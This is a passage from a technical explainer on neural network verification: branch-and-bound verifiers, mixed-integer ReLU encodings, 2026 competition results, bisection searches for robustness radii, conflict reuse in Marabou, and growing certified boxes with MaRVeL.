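Splitting on inputs works here too. Cutting the box at x1 = 0 gives a left half where the sum is at most 0.53 and a right half where the limit is 1.07, which is still too high. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.2 gives limits of 0.72 and 0.96, so this proof also takes five computations. But Zhang and colleagues note that in the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of input features. Cutting each of 20 features in half once gives about a million boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List,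 therefore splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. Input splits produce boxes, which are useful when searching for a region to map.

### Solving a subproblem exactly

A mixed-integer program can describe an unstable ReLU exactly. It uses one extra binary variable d, which indicates whether the neuron is active, and four linear constraints that relate the output a to the input z.

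| Constraint | If d = 1 | If d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 |
| a ≥ z | a ≥ z | a ≥ z |
| a ≤ u·d | a ≤ u, which always holds | a ≤ 0 |
| a ≤ z - l·(1 - d) | a ≤ z | a ≤ z - l, which always holds |

When d = 1, the constraints force a = z and z ≥ 0. When d = 0, they force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. The last two constraints are called big-M constraints because each restricts a at one value of d and contains a constant large enough to make it redundant at the other.

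Any sufficiently large constants give the same exact answer, but the choice affects how fast the solver finds it. The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four constraints into the triangle relaxation. In the two-input example with limit 0.4, the tightest constants are l = -0.8 and u = 0.8, and the first lower bound on the margin is -0.2. With -10 and 10 instead, the first bound is -9.4, so the solver has to do much more branching. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, runs its own bound propagation to tighten these constants before it passes a smaller network to a mixed-integer solver.

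The solver also works by branch and bound. When it sets d to 1 or 0, it makes the same split as a verifier that fixes the neuron's sign.

To decide a query, the solver minimises the margin, using one program for each rival class if there are more than two classes. The input features are variables in the program, so a solution includes a specific input as well as the minimum. At limit 0.6, the solver returns a margin of -0.2 and an input with x1 = 0.6, which is the worst counterexample in the box. At limit 0.4, the minimum is 0.2, which proves the property, and the returned input is where the prediction comes closest to changing.

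While it runs, the solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the smallest margin, as *E-Globe* does. An early-exit verifier can stop the solver as soon as one of the bounds decides the query, while an optimal verifier must run it until the two bounds meet.

### Why a proof usually takes longer than a counterexample

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, even if many branches are still open. To prove the property, it must close every branch, so a single difficult branch can use up the whole time limit.

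The competition gives a rough measure of this difference because one entry, SuperSimple, never splits. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then tries two kinds of bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. The main track had 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of queries decided |
|---|---|---|---|
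| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. More than half of the counterexamples come from one set of sentence classifiers, on which each tool found all 662. Without that set, the gap is smaller but still large, at 66% and 24%. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may have reduced the number of proofs it found.

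Running times show the same pattern. On several queries about the collision avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample in under half a second, while its proofs there typically took around two seconds. A more extreme case is a set of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and -1. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them, and no tool proved any.

Counterexamples can be hard to find, though. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 60 queries, many with counterexamples that it had hidden from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. A search that relies only on attacks would have no counterexample to work with on such networks.

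Verifiers have improved considerably since the first ones. When Katz and colleagues checked the collision avoidance networks in 2017, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries in this set, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

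Four tools also solved all 100 queries in a set encoding random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Verification still takes exponential time in the worst case, but these formulas did not trigger it.

### Visiting suspicious branches first

Plain branch and bound processes subproblems in the order it created them. This order determines how much work the verifier does before it finds the first counterexample, but it hardly matters for a proof, because the verifier must then close every branch anyway.

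Oliva, the verifier that Zhang and colleagues developed, gives each open subproblem a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · (number of splits so far / number of neurons) + (1 - λ) · (lower bound / lowest bound in the tree)

A strongly negative bound suggests that the real margin may be negative too. A negative bound is stronger evidence of this after many splits than at the start, because less relaxation error remains to explain it. With the default λ of 0.5, the bound dominates the score on large networks. In a network with 3,172 neurons, 20 splits add only 0.003 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

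The greedy version of Oliva always follows the branch with the higher score. A second version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices early and fewer later. If two branches score 0.7 and 0.5, this version takes the lower-scoring one about 41% of the time at first and about 11% after 200 rounds. A different random seed leads to a different path through the tree, so a user can rerun a failed search with a new seed.

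Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 robustness queries over five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The greedy version solved 539 of them, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT, 307 for α,β-CROWN and 276 for a plain branch-and-bound baseline. The median speedup over that baseline was 2.2 times. The best single result was the 80 times that Zhang and colleagues advertise, and on one query Oliva was about 50 times slower. The gains came from queries with counterexamples, while on queries that ended in a proof, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time.

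### Skipping levels of the tree

In a proof, the lower bound tends to rise as the verifier fixes more signs along one path of the tree, and the path closes once the bound is positive. Plain branch and bound computes the bound at every level. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that avoids many of these computations by fixing several signs at once.

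One version of BMiner doubles the length of its jumps until it reaches a positive bound, then uses binary search to find the first level where the bound is positive. The other version extrapolates. If the bound rises from -2 at the root to -1.5 after four splits, it would reach zero after 16 splits at that rate, so BMiner tries level 16 next. If it overshoots, it has to search back towards the root. Finding the earliest level matters because every sign that BMiner fixes on a path leaves a sibling branch with the opposite sign, which the proof must also cover.

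This approach assumes that the bound rises steadily, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee, because it optimises the relaxation anew at each step. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths on four of their five networks, and along 72% on the fifth. A fall in the bound can slow BMiner but can't make a proof wrong, because BMiner closes a path only after computing a positive bound.

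On average, the extrapolating version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The largest reduction on a single query was 44.7%, and in the worst case BMiner took 16.7% longer. The doubling version took only about 4% less time. Most of the benefit came from long paths, and there is little to skip in a tree that has almost none. In one query, on paths of 16 to 40 splits, extrapolation needed 6.3 bound computations on average, compared with 11.2 for doubling.

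Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva, on 500 queries over the same five networks.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, doubling | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva is well behind α,β-CROWN here, although it was far ahead in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both papers. The choice of queries may explain part of the reversal. Zhang and colleagues used their own baseline to set the radius for each image, keeping a radius once the baseline had to split. Both studies also list only eight-core processors, while α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor to bound many subproblems in parallel. Neither result therefore shows which tool is faster in normal use. The finding that Oliva produces more counterexamples and BMiner completes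 more proofs is more reliable, because it follows from their designs. A region search needs both proofs and counterexamples, because it queries boxes on either side of the boundary.

### Using a failed counterexample to choose the next split

The size of the tree also depends on which neuron the verifier splits. Verifiers commonly split neurons with a wide range of inputs or a large average effect on the margin. Li and colleagues argue that this choice leaves useful evidence unused. A spurious counterexample is an input at which the relaxation failed, so the verifier can check which neurons caused the failure.

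In one example, two neurons affect the output equally. Neuron A's input ranges from -2 to 18 and neuron B's from -4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split A. At the spurious counterexample, A receives 8 and B receives 0. The relaxation allows A to output up to 9, which is 1 more than its real output, and B to output up to 2, which is 2 more than its real output. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at the input that blocked the proof.

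In the two-input example, both neurons have the same range, so we can't use width to choose between them. At the spurious counterexample (0.4, -0.4), the relaxation overestimates the first neuron by 0.4 and is exact for the second, so the rule picks the first. The example is symmetric, so either choice leads to a proof with five bounds. In a network with thousands of neurons, a poor choice can double the remaining work without raising the bound.

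The method, DRG-BaB, weights each neuron's error by its effect on the relaxed margin. Li and colleagues measure this effect on the relaxation rather than the real network because they want to repair the relaxation. They considered two other sources for the suspect input. Linear programming would give a more precise point, but it runs on the CPU and would delay thousands of subproblems on the GPU. A failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property, which gives no information about where the relaxation went wrong. They built the method into α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on image classifiers.

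The verifier uses these spurious counterexamples internally, and this works even when the region turns out to be safe. The verifier does not return them to the outer search.

### Safe regions that remain hard to prove

Some of the hardest queries come from networks trained specifically for provable robustness. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries over six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Overall, 5% of the queries (2,994) timed out, and on one network 14% did. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone would take about 830 hours.

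For the competition, he selected 60 of these queries across the range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

When a verifier times out on an ordinary network, the timeout does not show whether the region was safe, which makes failed proofs hard to study. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this by constructing networks so that each region can be mathematically proved safe in advance. Adjustable parameters make the verifier's task harder without changing the answer. They ran five leading verifiers on these networks and found that different constructions are difficult for different parts of a verifier.

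One construction uses pairs of neurons that are never inactive at the same time. For example, one neuron receives x + 0.1 and the other receives -x + 0.1, with x between -1 and 1. Either neuron can be inactive, but the larger of the two outputs is always at least 0.1. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both outputs to be 0, so it can't prove that the larger one is positive. Splitting on the sign of each neuron's input rules out the case where both are inactive, but the number of sign combinations grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

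A second construction, for image networks, uses pairs of ReLUs that add different constants to the same input, and subtracts the ReLU with the smaller constant from the one with the larger. The difference is never negative, and the margin is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences. Suppose the shared input s lies between -1 and 1 and the two neurons receive s + 0.1 and s - 0.1. The triangle relaxation relaxes each neuron separately, so it allows a difference as low as -0.405.

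Now suppose there are 1,000 such pairs with independent inputs, and the constant is 0.1. The real margin is at least 0.1, but the first bound is -0.305. One split can settle a pair, but this changes the average by less than 0.001. Every branch therefore needs more than 500 splits, which gives more than 2^500 branches in any search order. To avoid this, a verifier would need a constraint that links the two neurons in a pair, and the proof would then need no splits. α,β-CROWN looks for constraints of this general kind, known as cutting planes.

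Other constructions have short proofs that a general-purpose verifier does not look for. In one, the margin is a constant minus a sum of ReLUs, so its minimum over a box always lies at a corner. The two-input example has this form. At limit 0.4, its four corners have margins of 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1, which proves the whole box safe. Branch and bound doesn't use this fact and computes five bounds. Checking every corner takes far more computation as the number of relevant features grows, since a box with 20 of them has about a million corners.

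Troxell and colleagues also create hard queries from ordinary ReLU networks. They use mixed-integer programming to compute the exact robustness radius, then run the verifier on a ball with a slightly smaller radius. This ball is safe, but its lowest margin is close to zero, so even a small relaxation error prevents a proof. In the two-input example, the lowest margin is 0.2 at radius 0.4 and only 0.02 at radius 0.49. A radius search also produces such queries, because the radii it tests move closer to the exact radius with every step.

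## Finding the largest safe radius by repeated queries

A ball around a reference input has only one adjustable number, its radius, so the radius search is the simplest search that uses both of a verifier's definite answers. Proofs raise the lower bound on the robustness radius, and counterexamples lower the upper bound.

### Bisection

Balls around the same input are nested, so as the radius grows, the correct answer changes from "safe" to "unsafe" only once, at the robustness radius. Bisection tightens a lower and an upper bound on this radius.

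```
low  = 0                                  <- safe: only the reference input
high = distance of a known counterexample <- refuted

while high - low > precision and time remains:
    r = (low + high) / 2
    query the ball of radius r
    if the answer is "proved":            low  = r
    if it is a counterexample x:          high = distance of x
    if the query times out:               pick another r between low and high

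return low, high
```

Throughout the loop, the ball of radius `low` is proved safe and the ball of radius `high` contains a known counterexample. The robustness radius is therefore above `low` and at most `high`. A user who stops the search early still gets a correct but wider interval.

An interval of length L shrinks to at most L/2^n after n definite answers at midpoints, so log2(L/p) queries, rounded up, are enough to reach a precision of p. For an initial length of 1 and a precision of 0.001, ten queries are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. A precision of 0.0001 takes four more. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input features, so an image with 784 pixels needs no more queries than the two-input example, although each query may take far longer.

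In the two-input example, the input (0.9, 0) has a margin of -0.8, so the search can start with the interval from 0 to 0.9.

| Radius queried | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Proved | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| 0.675 | Counterexample (0.6, 0.1), margin -0.2 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| 0.525 | Counterexample (0.51, 0), margin -0.02 | 0.45 to 0.51 |

In the second query, the refutation alone implies that the radius is at most 0.675. But the counterexample (0.6, 0.1) is only 0.6 away from the reference input, so the upper end of the interval drops to 0.6. A search that ignored these distances would have an interval of length 0.1125 after three queries, almost twice the 0.06 in the table. Using the distances requires no extra queries, but no counterexample lies closer than the robustness radius, so the possible improvement shrinks as the midpoint approaches that radius.

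A search can often lower the upper end further by running the network on points between the same counterexample and the reference input. Scaling (0.6, 0.1) down by a sixth gives (0.5, 0.083), where the margin is exactly 0, so the upper end drops to the true radius of 0.5. The nearest violating input may not always lie on this line, but running the network takes far less time than a query. Only a proof can raise the lower end, so with the interval from 0.45 to 0.5, the search still needs six proofs to reach a precision of 0.001, and attacks can't replace them.

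If the user knows no counterexample, the search must first find an unsafe radius to use as an upper bound. The tool QVIP (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this for quantized networks, which compute with whole numbers of a few bits each. It queries radius 10, then 20, then 30, and so on until the verifier returns a counterexample, then bisects between that radius and the one 10 below it. The inputs are also whole numbers, so the search has found the exact largest safe radius once the two bounds differ by 1.

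### Asking once for the nearest counterexample

A mixed-integer program can return the nearest counterexample, which is (0.5, 0) in the example, so a single call can give the exact radius. LEVIS, a method for finding large certified balls, uses such a program.

The direct program replaces ten calls with one, but that call must include a proof that every smaller ball is safe. The solver also needs limits on each neuron's input that hold for every radius in the search range. In the example, these limits are -1.8 and 1.8 for radii up to 0.9, while a single query at radius 0.45 can use -0.9 and 0.9, which gives a tighter relaxation. Zhang and colleagues tried the direct program on quantized networks and found that it worked only on small ones, so QVIP uses bisection.

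In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) chose bisection because it works with any verifier, so they could change verifiers when a network had layers that the first one did not support. Direct optimisation requires a tool built for it, such as MIPVerify or MarabouOpt.

### What a timeout does to the interval

When a query times out, neither end of the search interval moves, and repeating the query would probably lead to another timeout. Elsaleh and colleagues, in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead try radii progressively farther from the midpoint on both sides. Suppose the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.51 and the query at 0.48 times out. The search next tries 0.465, a quarter of the way up from the bottom. If that also times out, it tries 0.495, a quarter of the way down from the top. If that times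 out too, it tries an eighth of the way from each end, at 0.4575 and 0.5025.

The rule makes sense because small balls tend to be easier to prove safe and large ones easier to refute. The ball of radius 0.465 has a lowest margin of 0.07, compared with 0.04 at 0.48. The attempt at 0.495 is unlucky because that ball is still safe but has a lowest margin of only 0.01, which can't be known in advance.

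Answers away from the midpoint also remove less of the interval. A proof at 0.465 shortens it by a quarter instead of half, so ten queries are enough only if every midpoint query gets a definite answer. With an incomplete verifier, "unknown" has the same effect as a timeout, and only an attack can lower the upper end.

### Nearest adversarial examples with Reluplex

Researchers used bisection early on to test attacks and defences. An attack alone cannot show whether a new defence has moved adversarial examples further away or only made them harder to find. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, answered this question for a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They used Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had applied to the collision avoidance networks.

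For each of ten images, one experiment used Reluplex to search for the nearest input in each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 searches per network. The robustness radius of an image is the smallest of its nine results. Because Reluplex was slow, an attack supplied the initial upper bound for each search to save time. This bound averaged 0.042 for the searches that finished on the ordinary network. Starting from 0.042, six queries are enough to reach the chosen precision of 0.001.

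They repeated the searches on an adversarially trained copy of the network, whose training data included inputs found by an attack. The distances here are in the maximum norm.

| Network | Searches finished | Average distance found by the attack | Average distance after bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

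The attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average, but in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. The attack follows the gradient, so it can stop at a local optimum.

To measure the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases in which the search finished on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack give a factor of 4.3, so the attack alone would have led to the same conclusion here, but only the proofs rule out a closer adversarial example that the attack missed. In seven of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 13% on average. The comparison leaves out the 55 cases in which at least one search did not finish, and these may behave differently.

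Exact search was practical only at this small scale. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that Reluplex could take a few hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

### Reusing conflicts between queries

A radius search queries the same network over nested regions, but verifiers normally start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues store what the verifier has ruled out and reuse it in later queries.

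These verifiers store conflicts, which are combinations of neuron signs that no counterexample to the query can have. Branch and bound finds a conflict whenever it proves that a branch contains no counterexample. In the two-input example at radius 0.675, the margin is 1 wherever both neurons are inactive, so the verifier records the conflict "x1 + x2 negative and x1 - x2 negative".

Whether a conflict is still valid in another query depends on how the two queries are related. A query here consists of an input region and a set of forbidden outputs, and asks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. One query refines another if

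- both concern the same network,
- its input region lies within the other's, and
- its set of forbidden outputs lies within the other's.

The query at radius 0.525 refines the query at radius 0.675 because both have the same forbidden outputs and the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

A conflict found for a query holds for every refinement of that query. If a combination of signs is possible in the refinement, some input in the refinement's region has those signs and produces a forbidden output. This input also lies in the original query's region, its output is forbidden there too, and its neurons have the same signs because the network is the same. The combination is therefore possible in the original query, so it cannot be a conflict there.

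Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction.

| Result at radius r | Where else it holds |
|---|---|
| Proof | At every smaller radius |
| Conflict | At every smaller radius |
| Counterexample | At every larger radius, and at smaller ones down to its own distance |

To use the conflicts, Elsaleh and colleagues added a SAT solver, a program for solving logical constraints on true-or-false variables, to the verifier Marabou. At each branch, Marabou first runs its usual bound propagation. The SAT solver then compares the signs fixed so far with the inherited conflicts. If the branch contains a whole conflict, Marabou closes the branch. If the branch contains all but one of a conflict's signs and the remaining neuron is not yet fixed, that neuron must have the opposite of its sign in the conflict. In the example, once Marabou makes the first neuron inactive, the second must be active,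 so Marabou skips the case where it is inactive.

Bisection limits how many conflicts later queries can reuse. After a proof at radius r, the search only queries larger radii, where the conflicts from that proof may not hold. Later queries therefore inherit conflicts only from queries that ended in a refutation or a timeout, and a verifier that finds a counterexample quickly may record few conflicts before it does.

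FaVeX, a tool that looks for features that can vary freely, reuses branches of earlier search trees. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the radius fixed and verifies a group of test inputs together to reduce the total time.

### Three experiments with conflict reuse

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without conflict reuse on three tasks.

| Task | Measure | Without reuse | With reuse |
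|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, 1,000 images | Average time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |
| | Radii found | 160 | 185 |
| Input splitting, 491 queries | Average time | 84.1 s | 43.9 s |
| | Queries solved | 489 | 491 |
| Feature sets, 70 images | Average features kept fixed | 848.5 | 844.2 |

The radius experiment used handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts from earlier queries made the search 1.35 times as fast. The verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but the reused conflicts closed a branch or fixed a sign only about eight times per image.

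The second task came from a controller for docking a spacecraft with a four-dimensional state. To show that such a controller works, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must fall as the spacecraft approaches its goal. Here the function was a neural network. A counterexample-guided loop trained it, checked it with a verifier, and added each counterexample to the training data. This loop produced 680 queries. Marabou solved 189 of them without splitting, so conflict reuse could not help with those, and the comparison covers the other 491.

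Each of the 491 queries started with a five-second time limit. After a timeout, the search cut the widest input interval in half and queried both halves with a limit 1.5 times as long, up to 20 minutes in total. Reusing conflicts nearly doubled the speed, even though there were only 7.9 conflicts and 1.7 uses on average. The query on each half refines the one that timed out, so every conflict from that attempt remains valid. Elsaleh and colleagues attribute the larger gain to this structure. A single use near the top of the search tree can also save a lot of work, which may explain why so few uses had such an effect.

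The third task was to find a small set of features whose values guarantee the prediction however the other features vary. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse, and the comparison is limited to these. Reuse reduced the average set size by four features, or 0.5%. In the first 20 seconds or so it did not help and sometimes slowed the search slightly, because recording conflicts takes time. After that, the search with reuse tended to reach smaller sets sooner. The verifier can reuse conflicts here only after a refutation or a timeout, because after a proof the search moves on to different features and the new query does not refine the old one.

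### Why so few searches finish

Even with reuse, Marabou found the largest safe radius for fewer than one image in five. An unfinished search still returns a radius proved safe and a larger one proved unsafe. It counts as unsolved only because these radii differ by more than 0.001.

The low count also depends on the time allowed, which Elsaleh and colleagues do not state for this task. Bosman and colleagues searched for the radius on 12 digit classifiers, one of which has the same name and shape as the network in Elsaleh's experiment. For each classifier, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, left out those it misclassified, and obtained a safe radius for all 2,301 remaining pairs of image and network. Failed queries left a gap between the two ends in only 61 of these searches.

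Their searches were easier because the 200 candidate radii were spaced 0.002 apart, which is half as precise. But they took much longer, since each query could run for an hour. An ordinary bisection took 2.8 hours of processor time per image on average, so 1,000 images would take a single processor core almost four months.

Bisection over 200 candidate radii should take at most eight queries per image, but across the 12 classifiers it took an average of 12.7 and a maximum of 74. Most of the excess came from queries that ran out of memory, which made up 39% of all queries. Without failed and cancelled queries, about 7.5 per image remain, as the formula predicts.

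Bosman and colleagues also tried running several queries at once. With two queries, they divided the interval into three parts. The search cancels the query for the smaller radius if the verifier proves the larger one safe, and cancels the query for the larger radius if the verifier refutes the smaller one.

| Queries at once | Average queries per image | Processor time per image | Elapsed time per image |
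|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

Running two queries at once shortened the wait by about a third but used a quarter more processor time. Running eight shortened it by more than half but used 2.7 times as much processor time. All five settings found the same radii.

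Balls just inside the exact radius are especially hard to prove safe because their lowest margin is close to zero, so the ten queries are not equally hard. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on a quantized digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons and 6-bit weights, giving QVIP two hours per query. QVIP solved 97% of the queries at a radius of 2 pixel steps out of 255, only 28% at radius 10, and 92% at radius 30. Each radius used different images, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the dip at radius 10 is far too large to be explained by the choice of images. Most small balls were safe and most large ones were not, and the hard queries were at radii in between.

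The same difficulty affects complete radius searches. On two smaller networks, QVIP found the exact radius for 68 and 59 of 100 images within two hours each. The average radii were 9 and 5, counting only the finished searches.

The gaps are wider for larger and more robust networks. Bosman and colleagues ran more searches, again with a one-hour limit per query, and used α,β-CROWN on GPUs for the traffic-sign and convolutional networks below.

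| Network | Training | Searches with failed queries between the two ends | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | Ordinary | 5% | 0.002 |
| | Adversarial | 35% | 0.003 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | Ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| | Adversarial | 85% | 0.029 |
| Digits, convolutional | Ordinary | 78% | 0.016 |
| | Adversarial | 100% | 0.036 |

On one adversarially trained classifier of small colour photographs, the verifier did not solve a single query for 62% of the images.

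These results conflict with those of Carlini and colleagues, whose searches finished more than twice as often on the adversarially trained network. They could not explain this, and found no significant difference in how many neurons changed sign on the way to the adversarial example. The two studies used different verifiers and networks of very different sizes, so neither shows that adversarial training makes verification easier or harder in general. For a digit classifier whose training included bounds on its behaviour over whole regions, the average gap was 0.006, half that of the ordinary version.

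### What the radii of a whole test set show

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images on which a network is robust at one fixed radius. Bosman and colleagues show that the choice of radius can change which network looks better. At a radius of 0.012, one of their digit classifiers was robust on every training image that it classified correctly and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Finding the largest safe radius for each image allows the networks to be compared at every radius they tested.

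A modest sample may be enough to estimate this distribution. On five of the networks, the radii of 100 training images did not differ significantly from those of 400 others. The radii of training and test images did not differ significantly either. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. But with only about 100 images per network, the test could easily miss a moderate departure from that shape.

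An average radius over all images can hide differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the radii for digit classifiers differed significantly between classes in most cases. Across pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged only 0.39, so an image with a large radius for one network may have a small radius for another.

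## Growing a box or a ball until counterexamples stop it

Unlike a radius search, a box search requires choosing which sides to extend as well as how far, because extending one side can limit how far another can be extended.

### Many maximal boxes

A certified box is maximal if widening any side would include a counterexample. Suppose a search in the two-input example starts at (0, 0) and moves one limit at a time as far as it can. If it raises the upper limit of x1 first, it stops just below 0.5, because the margin at (0.5, 0) is 0. It can then move the lower limit of x1 to -1. But x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 must both stay below 1, and x1 can be almost 0.5, so x2 can only range from -0.5 to 0.5.

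If the search widens x2 first, x2 can take almost its whole range from -1 to 1. The upper limit of x1 then has to stay near 0.

| Region around (0, 0) | Area | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Largest uniform ball | 1 | 1 |
| [-1, 0.5] × [-0.5, 0.5], from widening x1 upwards first | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| [-1, 0] × [-1, 1], from widening x2 first | 2 | 1.5 |

There are infinitely many other maximal boxes. For every u between 0 and 0.5, the box with x1 from -1 to u and x2 from -(1 - u) to 1 - u cannot grow on any side, and its area is 2(1 - u²). A search can approach these boxes but not reach them, because the margin is zero on part of their edge and a tie counts as a violation. So in practice, "maximal" means maximal up to a small tolerance.

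The order in which features are widened also matters on real data. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens an explanation's intervals one feature at a time in a chosen order. Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, found that features widened early can leave almost no room for later ones. Widening every feature partway before finishing any of them gave explanations that covered up to 72.6% more inputs but took 56% more computation time.

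### How MaRVeL grows a box

MaRVeL, a program by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, avoids a fixed order by moving all the limits at once. It looks for a box around the reference input that maximises

size of the box + λ · (lowest margin in the box).

The size is a norm of the widths, and the implementation uses their sum. The second term steers the box away from the nearest decision boundary, and λ sets its weight. A box with a high score can still contain a counterexample, so MaRVeL sends every candidate to a verifier and returns only a box that the verifier has proved to contain none.

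```
box = the reference input alone
repeat:
    ask the verifier for the lowest-margin inputs in box
    if the lowest margin is positive:
        proved = box
    otherwise:
        freeze limits so that the counterexamples stay outside
        box = proved
    stop if every limit is frozen
    move the free limits by one small step

return proved
```

The verifier first runs DeepPoly, a fast bound propagation method, to rule out classes that can't overtake the predicted one anywhere in the box. For each remaining class, it solves a mixed-integer program to find the lowest margin and the inputs where it occurs.

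MaRVeL chooses a direction by estimating how the lowest margin changes when the limits move. The mixed-integer program can't be differentiated because it contains binary variables, so MaRVeL computes the gradient of the network's margin at each lowest-margin input, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It averages these gradients, giving more weight to inputs with lower margins, and applies each feature's derivative to both of that feature's limits. Both limits then tend to move towards higher margins.

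λ scales the margin gradient to λ0 times the length of the size gradient. λ0 starts at 0.99, and MaRVeL reduces it after every refutation and whenever the box grows too slowly, so that size counts for more as the search goes on. It rescales the combined gradient to length 1, multiplies it by a small constant step size, and corrects any limit that would exclude the reference input.

Suppose the current box in the two-input example is [-0.4, 0.4]² and the verifier returns (0.4, 0.1), where the margin is 0.2. Near this point, the margin falls by 2 for each unit increase in x1 and does not depend on x2. Before the final rescaling, the limits move as follows.

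| Limit | From the size term | From the margin term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of x1 | -1 | -1.4 | -2.4 |
| Upper limit of x1 | +1 | -1.4 | -0.4 |
| Lower limit of x2 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Upper limit of x2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The box grows fastest to the left, where there is most room, and loses a little range on the right so that x2 can widen. With tiny steps, λ0 fixed at 0.99, and a verifier that returns both right-hand corners once they have the lowest margin, the box meets the boundary at about [-1, 0.27] × [-0.73, 0.73]. Its area is 1.86, between the areas of the two boxes found by widening one limit at a time.

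### Which limits to freeze

Suppose the verifier has proved the box [-0.4, 0.4]² robust and MaRVeL next tries [-0.55, 0.55]². The lowest margin in the larger box is -0.1, and the verifier returns the counterexample (0.55, 0.5). Both coordinates exceed the proved upper limit of 0.4, so freezing either feature's upper limit at 0.4 keeps the point out of every later box. If limits only move outwards, the choice of which one to freeze affects how far the rest of the box can grow.

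| Frozen at 0.4 | Box the search can approach | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of x1 | [-1, 0.4] × [-0.6, 0.6] | 1.68 |
| Upper limit of x2 | From [-1, 0.5] × [-0.5, 0.4] to [-1, 0.4] × [-0.6, 0.4] | 1.35 to 1.4 |
| Both | [-1, 0.4] × [-0.6, 0.4] | 1.4 |

With both limits frozen, the final box is not maximal, because x2 could still rise to 0.6.

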